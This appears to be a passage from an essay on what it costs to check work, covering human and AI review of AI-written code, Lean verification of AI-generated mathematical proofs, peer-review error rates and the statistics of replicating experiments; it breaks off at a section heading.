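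The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used better judges. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

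The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to correct for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. The models' corrected scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their test scores, compared with 35 points before the correction. Even on the corrected figures, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

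These results allow a rough estimate of the share of unacceptable patches that the tests caught, judging acceptability by the maintainers' decisions. The five models tried 95 problems each, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed. Subtracting the 24-point gap leaves about 32% that were good enough to merge and 68% that weren't. The tests rejected 44% of all attempts, so they caught 44/68, or about 65%, of the unacceptable patches. Using the uncorrected gap lowers that share to 56%. Both estimates assume, as METR does, that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

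METR checked that assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, in which OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether the particular patches that failed were acceptable, and many of them were presumably wrong. A sample of 27 is also too small to rule out a true rate of nearly one in five.

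The maintainers' objections ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. A company in a hurry might overlook the style. Some of the patches would probably have been accepted if the models had been given better instructions or a chance to respond to the reviewer. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and newer models may do better.

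How capable a model appears depends heavily on how its work is checked. METR estimated how long a task takes a human when a given model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large gap between them its most robust finding from that analysis.

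Human review is also imperfect. If the projects were right to merge those 47 human patches, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of them. Much of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They were also reviewing code that was several years old, without the automated checks that normally run alongside a review.

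### The price of a human review

METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change from scratch. Dividing one by the other would give the cost ratio r for code review directly, but METR published neither set of times.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) allows a cruder estimate. It reports on 24 interviews and a survey with 2,590 usable responses at a large multinational software company. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week reviewing code. If the rest of a 40-hour week went into producing code, r would be between about 0.18 and 0.33. Meetings and other duties take up some of that time, which pushes the true ratio up. But the survey covered people who had recently commented on code, and they may review more than their colleagues do, which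 would make the estimate too high. The range includes the 0.27 that OpenAI's graders produced for office work in general, but neither measurement is precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

The ratio is higher when AI does most of the writing. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, its developers were each spending an average of $856 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and opening about 44 pull requests a month, which is roughly $19 of AI use per pull request. Assuming a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, a review that takes 12 minutes or more costs more than the AI use. The $19 leaves out the developer's time directing the tool, so the full cost of producing the code is higher and r is lower than this comparison suggests.

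Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. Generating code can therefore cost more as people hand over more of the work, even though it takes less human effort.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. A study by He and colleagues used records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared the change in each developer's output after that person started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

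The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI led a given developer to open about 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. There was little sign that people were gaming the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the typical pull request, but it grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

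The company also grew, so the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became shallower, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

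Because the total tripled, the shares alone don't show how the counts changed. The table below converts the shares into numbers of pull requests, scaled so that the company's total in early 2025 is 100.

| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

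People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the number that went through without any human review rose ninefold, and the number that someone approved without commenting nearly tripled.

Even so, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Programmers sometimes *revert*, or undo, a merged change, usually because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests that the follow-up changes reflected general activity rather than repairs.

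### Was the missing review redundant, or has the harm not shown yet?

The flat revert rate could mean that much of the earlier human review was redundant. If human review had been stopping many serious faults, reverts would probably have risen when a third of changes no longer received it. Before the announcement, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but others must have been a formality.

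They might also have stayed flat because AI reviewers, which examined most changes by the end, caught the same faults as the people they replaced. The company may also have chosen well which changes could skip human review. Late in the period it started approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review, and if these were mostly simple changes, the result doesn't show what would happen if people stopped reviewing difficult ones. He and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no group of similar changes that had neither kind of review.

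Reverts may miss delayed harm because they pick up changes that break something visibly and soon. METR's maintainers often rejected patches over code quality, but people don't revert a change merely because it is hard to read. Such code slows later work, though the slowdown may take years to appear. A security flaw can stay unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The largest increases in AI use came in early 2026, so much of the lightly reviewed code was only a few months old when the records ended.

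The evidence on follow-up fixes is also weaker than it first appears. It compares AI-written changes with other changes, but at this company both were about equally likely to get a human review, so the comparison shows little about what happens when nobody reviews a change. It also counts only fixes that the original author made in the same repository, so it misses fixes made by anyone else.

One result in the study points towards harm, because bug fixes increased more than new features. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI use had multiplied each developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and new-feature pull requests by 2.1. That would raise the ratio from one fix for every two features to about one for every 1.6. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code or to old bugs that developers finally had time for, but the records don't show which. AI tools also write more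 regular titles than people do, which affects how the changes were classified.

Based on the study, the loss of human review probably did not cause a large rise in faults that show up within days or weeks. The study gives almost no information about damage that takes longer to appear, which human reviewers are arguably most useful for preventing.

Not every setting shows the same decline in review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. AI-written code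 gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

### Whether AI review relieves the reviewers

If human attention is scarce, AI reviewers should help, and most of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed thought they did: 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% that it had made them faster. Yet 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted programming arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Reviewers can get faster and still fall behind, because when the number of changes doubles, they have to review each one in half the time to keep up.

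People who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. The tools may still help, since people with too much to review have the most reason to try them, and some interviewees said that was why they had started. The comparison group was also small, because 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and only 9% of the people invited took part in the survey. But the result counts against the idea that a company can fix a shortage of reviewers just by giving them AI tools.

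AI has made each code change harder to check. Almost half of the respondents said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their changes, while about a quarter said it had become less common. Sixty per cent said oversized changes had become more common. Reviewers used to check code less closely when it came from colleagues with a good record, but now they often can't tell how closely the author has looked at it. One interviewee described reviewing every pull request as closely as they would an intern's. Another described an AI-written fix to an email product that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in.

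These authors lower g by leaving work for the reviewer, which raises v. The respondents' preferred remedies included returning some of that work to authors, for example by having them run their code through an AI review and deal with the results before asking a colleague to look at it.

Open-source projects have less power to insist on this, because anyone can send them work. One concern that Agarwal and colleagues describe is that volunteers are left to check large numbers of poor AI-generated contributions. *Bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, face the same risk. Google paused most submissions to its open-source bug bounty on 1 October 2026, though the pause alone doesn't establish that the cost of checking reports was the reason.

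The time it takes to find a real flaw depends heavily on how many of the reports are worthless. Suppose each report takes an hour to check. If one in four describes a real flaw, finding one takes four hours on average. If AI-written reports, which are quick to produce, reduce that to one in forty, it takes forty hours, even though each report is no harder to check. A bounty programme can reduce this time by accepting only reports that include a working attack, which the maintainers can simply run.

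## What does it cost to check a mathematical proof?

Unlike software tests, which cover only the inputs somebody chose, a mathematical proof has to cover every case. Mathematicians can check a proof in two ways. A journal can ask an expert, called a referee, to read it as the author wrote it, or someone can rewrite it for a proof assistant such as Lean so that a computer can check it. The computer's check usually takes minutes, but the rewriting used to take months or years, and a person still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement.

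### What a referee's reading is worth

Written proofs leave out many steps because authors expect specialists to fill them in. Referees work through the parts that look doubtful and take some of the rest on trust, so checking a proof can take years and still leave them unsure whether it is correct.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more tightly than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After about four years, the head of the referee panel reported that the panel was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the proof anyway. Hales and his collaborators kept correcting it, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) includes a list of errors in the published version.

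Authors can be unsure of their own proofs too. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, publicly asked for a computer check of a theorem that he thought might be his most important, writing "Better be sure it's correct" (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

Expert review can also miss many errors in collections of problems. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed for testing AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These problems ask for an answer rather than a proof, so the figure doesn't measure how often journals publish false theorems.

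### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Suppose someone wants a computer to check that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the work has four steps:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language. This requires a definition of "even". Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, calls a number even if it equals r + r for some whole number r.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). The author can leave routine steps to programs called tactics, which search for them.
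3. Lean expands this into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference in it against fixed rules.
4. A person confirms that the formal statement means what the author claims to have proved.

The proof can come from any source because the kernel checks all of it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes, "You only need to trust the small kernel." If a tactic or an AI model makes a mistake in a proof, the kernel rejects it.

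In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel needed 33.7 minutes of standardised computing time to check the whole of Mathlib, which took hundreds of people years to write. The fastest independent checker needed 63 seconds. Both times come from the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares programs for checking Lean proofs.

Kernels can have faults too. The arena includes 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected them all, but nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one, and one of those accepted six. A perfect score doesn't prove that a kernel is sound, because the arena tests only the tricks that somebody thought to include. A project to prove Lean's kernel correct has already exposed a fault, which its developers then fixed. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof reduces the risk, since an invalid proof would have to get past all of them.

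The fourth step is harder to automate. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a guide for people who think they have proved something. Lean lets authors add assumptions, including false ones, and leave parts of a proof blank, but a single command lists every assumption a proof relies on. No command can check whether the statement is the right one. An author can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib doesn't already include a statement of the theorem, the guide calls for a Lean expert to confirm that the formal version matches the claim.

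### What formalisation cost before AI

Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Cook cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week.

Hales launched a project to formalise his Kepler proof in January 2003, expecting it to take perhaps 20 person-years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) recounts how the project grew into a large international collaboration after a 2009 conference in Hanoi and finished in August 2014. The collaborators also had to rewrite much of the written proof to suit the formal one. The computer check was unusually long because the proof relies on so many calculations. One part alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. At ten cents an hour, that part would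 cost $500, far less than 20 years of a mathematician's salary.

The same method works for programs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a formal proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. They counted about 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the code took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

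Dividing the effort for the proof by the effort for the code gives an r of about 9, or 5 if the work on reusable tools is excluded. Klein and colleagues expected that a second, similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof, which would lower r to about 3. Even that ratio is high compared with ordinary testing, but the proof covers every input. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly.

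Formalisation was already getting faster before AI did much of the work. A team led by Johan Commelin took about six months to confirm the part of Scholze's proof that had worried him most, and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* cites a 33-page research paper that volunteers formalised in three weeks, before its authors had submitted it to a journal. Many people worked on that project at once, so the total effort fell less than the elapsed time did.

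### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. The table combines the times in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with the kernel time from the Lean Kernel Arena, which also covers a related proof about the Euler equations.

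| Stage | Done by | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | About 10,000 AI agents at once | 88 hours |
| Formalising and verifying it in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |
| Checking the finished formal proof again | Lean's official kernel | 11.2 minutes |

The written paper is 166 pages long. At Barendregt and Wiedijk's rate of a page a week for undergraduate textbooks, formalising it would have taken one person more than three years, and research papers are much denser than those textbooks.

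Formalising the proof took 0.19 times as long as finding it, and rerunning the kernel takes about 0.002 times as long. The difference in money is far larger for the kernel, whose eleven minutes of computing cost a few cents. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI researchers estimated the cost of the agents' work at millions of dollars. OpenAI used a less capable model for the formalisation, and if it also used fewer agents, formalising the proof cost less than 0.19 times as much as finding it.

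Whether formalisation belongs in v or g depends on who does it. For the Kepler proof it was part of v, because Hales had already published the proof and the formal version was a way to check it. OpenAI delivered the Lean version with the result, as a certificate, so formalisation was part of g, and everyone else only has to run the kernel and read the statement.

### A true theorem can come with a faulty paper

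Lean accepted OpenAI's formal proof, but that doesn't establish that the 166-page paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why with a simpler example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof established the theorem, but the argument they had asked the model to formalize was still wrong.

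An AI system's Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to formalise, because nothing checks whether the two arguments match. The system writes the Lean proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean's kernel, and revises until the kernel accepts. If the written proof has an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. The Lean version also replaces a bound on the effect of the fluid's pressure with a different one, proved by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof therefore gives no assurance about either of these arguments in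 the paper, though they don't claim that either is wrong.

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the proof. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and anyone who borrows the paper's lemma for another problem is relying on a result that Lean hasn't checked.

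For people, comparing the two versions is "delicate and highly time consuming", according to Bastounis and colleagues. But when they pointed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages, it described the differences in a little over three minutes. Like a bug report, the description gives people specific claims to confirm, but it can't show that no other differences remain.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. In practice, a checker can send an ambiguous sentence back to its author, as with a program that is hard to follow.

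By mid-September, outside opinion favoured the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. Understanding the paper is taking longer. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof "on the human side".

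### The price of confirming the statement

The formal statement is a specification, and the best-documented check of such a statement so far took a day. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model over about six weeks. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

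The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Their checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
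- Does it exploit a fault in Lean's kernel?

Testers exported the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to a plain file, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with the check, and then ran several independent checkers on it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded run times of 3 minutes 15 seconds for con-leche and 27 minutes 42 seconds for another checker, nanoda, as reported in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

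A day was enough partly because other people had already done most of the work on the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, before anybody had a proof, so nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's argument. Sutherland tested the statement further by checking that the theorem implied other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

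OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory took longer to confirm. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and another of the million-dollar problems asks for a proof that it is mathematically consistent and has a second property. OpenAI announced a proof of consistency on 26 October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. If all five had worked on nothing else for those 15 days, that would be 75 person-days. The true figure is probably lower, and the committee had other decisions to make, so this is only a rough upper limit for the period after the announcement. The committee said of the accompanying 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim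 to fully understand" it.

Prose proofs can still be quick to reject. The day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres. One confirmed error is enough to send a proof back, but accepting this one would mean checking all 940 pages. Missing material can also keep readers from reaching a verdict. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, also claim a Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force, but they released their 79-page paper without a data file that readers need to check a key step.

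### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, where a family may include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That left more than 200 families with only a prose proof of their main result.

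OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Together these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but that figure counts only problems found within a day, so it isn't an error rate for the collection. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the news site Retraction Watch, reports that an OpenAI representative said the company had released about half the results without full verification.

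The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, not counting the problems the model failed to solve. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total comes to about 32 hours per family. The figures are OpenAI's own. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims of solving problems with a single agent in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them.

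Reading the manuscripts would take far longer. At one working week each, which is optimistic for many research papers, one specialist would need about 15 years to read the 719 that remain. Some are also hard to read. One mathematician looked up a problem of long-standing interest and found the paper so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

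The proofs without a Lean version need a very good check, because most attempts at hard problems fail. Suppose a model produces 4,000 claimed proofs, of which 372 are right. A check that catches 99% of the wrong ones still lets 36 through, so about 9% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the problems are harder and only 40 proofs are right, the same check lets through about 40 wrong ones, and half of the accepted proofs are wrong. *NOVA* calls this a contamination trap. As the easy discoveries run out, a check has to become stricter to keep the accepted results equally reliable. A kernel can meet such a standard, but a referee panel that is 99% certain after four years cannot do so for thousands of candidates.

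OpenAI says it will add more Lean proofs to the collection. Once somebody has checked that a proof's formal statement matches the theorem, readers will be able to confirm the theorem without working through its manuscript. The 372 families span many fields, and checking a statement that isn't already in Mathlib takes someone who knows both Lean and the relevant field.

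## What does it cost to check an experimental finding?

A mathematical proof contains, at least in principle, everything a reader needs to check it, but a paper about an experiment only reports what happened. If a technician mixed up two cages of mice, even a careful reader may find no trace of the mistake in the paper. To find out more, a checker has to get the data or rerun the experiment.

### Four ways to check a finding

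The table lists four checks on the paper discussed earlier, which claims that a drug shrinks tumours, assuming the experiment used mice. The checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What the checker does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Goes through the paper | Poor design, unsuitable statistics, conclusions that the results don't support | Anything the authors left out or misreported |
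| Reproduction | Runs the original analysis on the original data again | Coding mistakes and numbers copied wrongly | Bad data, or a bad choice of analysis |
| Re-analysis | Analyses the same data in other reasonable ways | Results that depend on one choice, such as leaving out two mice | Bad or unlucky data |
| Replication | Repeats the experiment with new mice | Flukes, and faults peculiar to the first laboratory | Design faults that both experiments share |

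The last three follow the definitions in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), which uses "robustness" for what a re-analysis tests.

### How many errors reviewers find

Most journals ask two or three experts to read a paper before publishing it. Some medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how well this works.

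For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the British Medical Journal. The 221 reviewers who responded mentioned an average of two. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a made-up trial of a migraine drug, with ten major errors, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

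Sara Schroter and colleagues describe the largest of these experiments in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). It involved 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

A single reviewer finds roughly 25% to 35% of the serious errors. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding a given error, two reviewers will find 51% of the errors between them and three will find 66%. The gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller in practice, because an error that one expert misses is often hard for others to spot too.

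A reviewer doesn't need to find every error to reject a bad paper, so the catch rate can be much higher for whole papers than for individual errors. In Baxt's experiment, 117 reviewers recommended rejection, 67 asked for revisions and 15 recommended acceptance. The catch rate s was 59% if only rejections count, and 92% if requests for revisions count too. The second figure is generous, because authors who fix only the errors that reviewers mention will return a paper that still contains most of the others.

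These experiments are old and cover only medicine. They also tested reviewers only on errors that a reader could find in the text, so they can't show how often reviewers miss invented or mislabelled data.

### Ma's proposal to make papers easier to check

Reviewers may miss so much partly because of how scientists write. Ma argues that scientists have something like a network in mind, in which evidence supports claims and claims depend on assumptions. To write a paper, they turn this network into a sequence of paragraphs. They leave out some assumptions because listing them would be tedious, and they may describe a limitation in one paragraph near the end without linking it to the claims it weakens.

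To rebuild the network, a reviewer has to find the main claims, which may differ slightly between the abstract and the conclusion, and match each to evidence in the figures, methods and appendices. Ma thinks this makes validity especially laborious to assess. By contrast, an expert can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and one figure.

Ma's remedy is a "blueprint", a graph that authors would publish with the paper. Its seven types of node include claims, evidence, assumptions and risks, and its links have labels such as "supports" and "contradicts". In a blueprint for the tumour paper, the claim that the drug shrinks tumours might have links to the measured tumour volumes and to the assumption that the scans measure volume accurately. A reviewer who doubts the scans could attach a risk to that part of the graph, and the author would have to answer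 it or downgrade the claim. Several reviewers could work on different parts at once. The software also flags some gaps, such as a claim that the author has marked as supported without attaching any evidence.

Mathematicians use similar graphs to plan formalisations, and Lean can confirm each step, but no program can determine whether a set of scans is good enough evidence for a claim about tumours.

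Whether blueprints save work overall depends on how many people check each paper. If making one takes an author 20 extra hours and saves each careful reader two hours, it takes ten careful readers to recover the author's time. Most papers have only two or three reviewers, so a blueprint would take more time than it saves for a paper that few others examine closely, but would save a lot of time for one that hundreds of researchers build on. AI systems could do much of the drafting, as Ma suggests, but someone would then have to confirm that the graph matches the research.

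Nobody knows how many hours a blueprint would add for authors or save for reviewers. Ma has built a working prototype but describes the saving as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and proposes small case studies to measure authors' extra work and reviewers' time. Ma also acknowledges that an author can hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large node, and that a dishonest author can invent a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. A blueprint's main advantage against dishonesty is that it commits its author to specific links, which a reviewer can challenge one by one.

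Even a perfect blueprint would reduce only the effort of reading, and would do little to help someone who wants to rerun the analysis but doesn't have the data.

### Reproduction is cheap when authors share their data and code

The best evidence on reproduction comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), 865 researchers analysed nearly 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

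Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, took a random sample of 600 papers and tried to obtain the data behind each by searching the paper and online archives and asking the authors. They got the data for 146 papers (24.3%), and both data and code for 122. For some of the others, they could rebuild the dataset from its original sources, such as a public survey.

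Analysts then tried to reproduce results from 145 papers. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if every number came within 15% of the published one and any p-value within 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.)

| What the analysts had | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
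| The authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Neither, so they rebuilt the dataset | 11.0% | 38.1% |
| All papers | 52.6% | 72.1% |

When a paper came with data and code, checking it often took almost no work. For 62.6% of those papers, the analysts only had to run the code. If the same rate holds for all 122 papers that came with both, about 76 of the original 600 papers, or one in eight, could be reproduced with little more than running the code. Most of the rest either can't be checked or require someone to write the analysis again.

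Shared data and code work like a certificate, but they probably explain only part of the difference between the rows of the table. Authors who share everything may also be more careful. A rebuilt dataset may differ from the original, so a failure in the third row is weak evidence that the paper is wrong.

Reproduction can't detect bad data either. If the technician mixed up the cages, the code will return the same wrong answer every time.

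A re-analysis takes more work, because each analyst has to decide again how to analyze the data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't, though all of them made defensible choices about such things as which other player characteristics to adjust for. A single re-analysis that disagrees with a paper therefore shows that the result is fragile, but not which analysis is right.

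### Why a replication can cost more than the original

For statistical reasons, a replication often needs many more subjects than the original experiment, so it may not be cheaper even though the people running it already know what to look for.

Suppose that untreated tumours average 10 mm across, and that individual tumours vary around this average with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the drug reduces the average by 1 mm, the *standardised effect* is 1/2, or 0.5. The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when the effect is real. With the usual two-sided 5% test and a normal approximation, the number of mice needed in each group is

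n = 2 × (1.96 + z)² / d²,

where d is the standardised effect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

An experimenter who expects an effect of 0.5 and accepts 80% power needs 2 × 2.80² / 0.25, or about 63 mice per group. A replicator who plans for an effect half that size and wants 90% power needs 2 × 3.24² / 0.0625, or about 336. If the cost is proportional to the number of mice, r is 336/63, or about 5.3. Halving the effect multiplies the number of mice by four, and the higher power multiplies it by another 1.34. Costs that don't depend on the number of mice, such as buying a scanner, bring r closer to 1.

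The replicator plans for a smaller effect because published effects tend to be too large. Suppose the true effect is 0.25 and many laboratories each test it with 63 mice per group. With so few mice, a result is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.35. About 29% of the laboratories will measure an effect that large, and their measurements will average about 0.46. If only these laboratories publish, journal readers will believe the effect is nearly twice its true size.

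Journals favour significant results. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that about 90% of the findings reported in a sample of 200 papers were significant.

If the replicator copies the original design and uses 63 mice per group, the replication has only a 29% chance of success even though the drug works, so the false rejection rate is 71%. With 336 mice per group, that rate falls to 10%. If the drug does nothing, either experiment has only a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the expected direction, so 97.5% of pure flukes would fail to replicate. The extra mice therefore mostly reduce the risk of rejecting a true finding.

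### The cancer biology project

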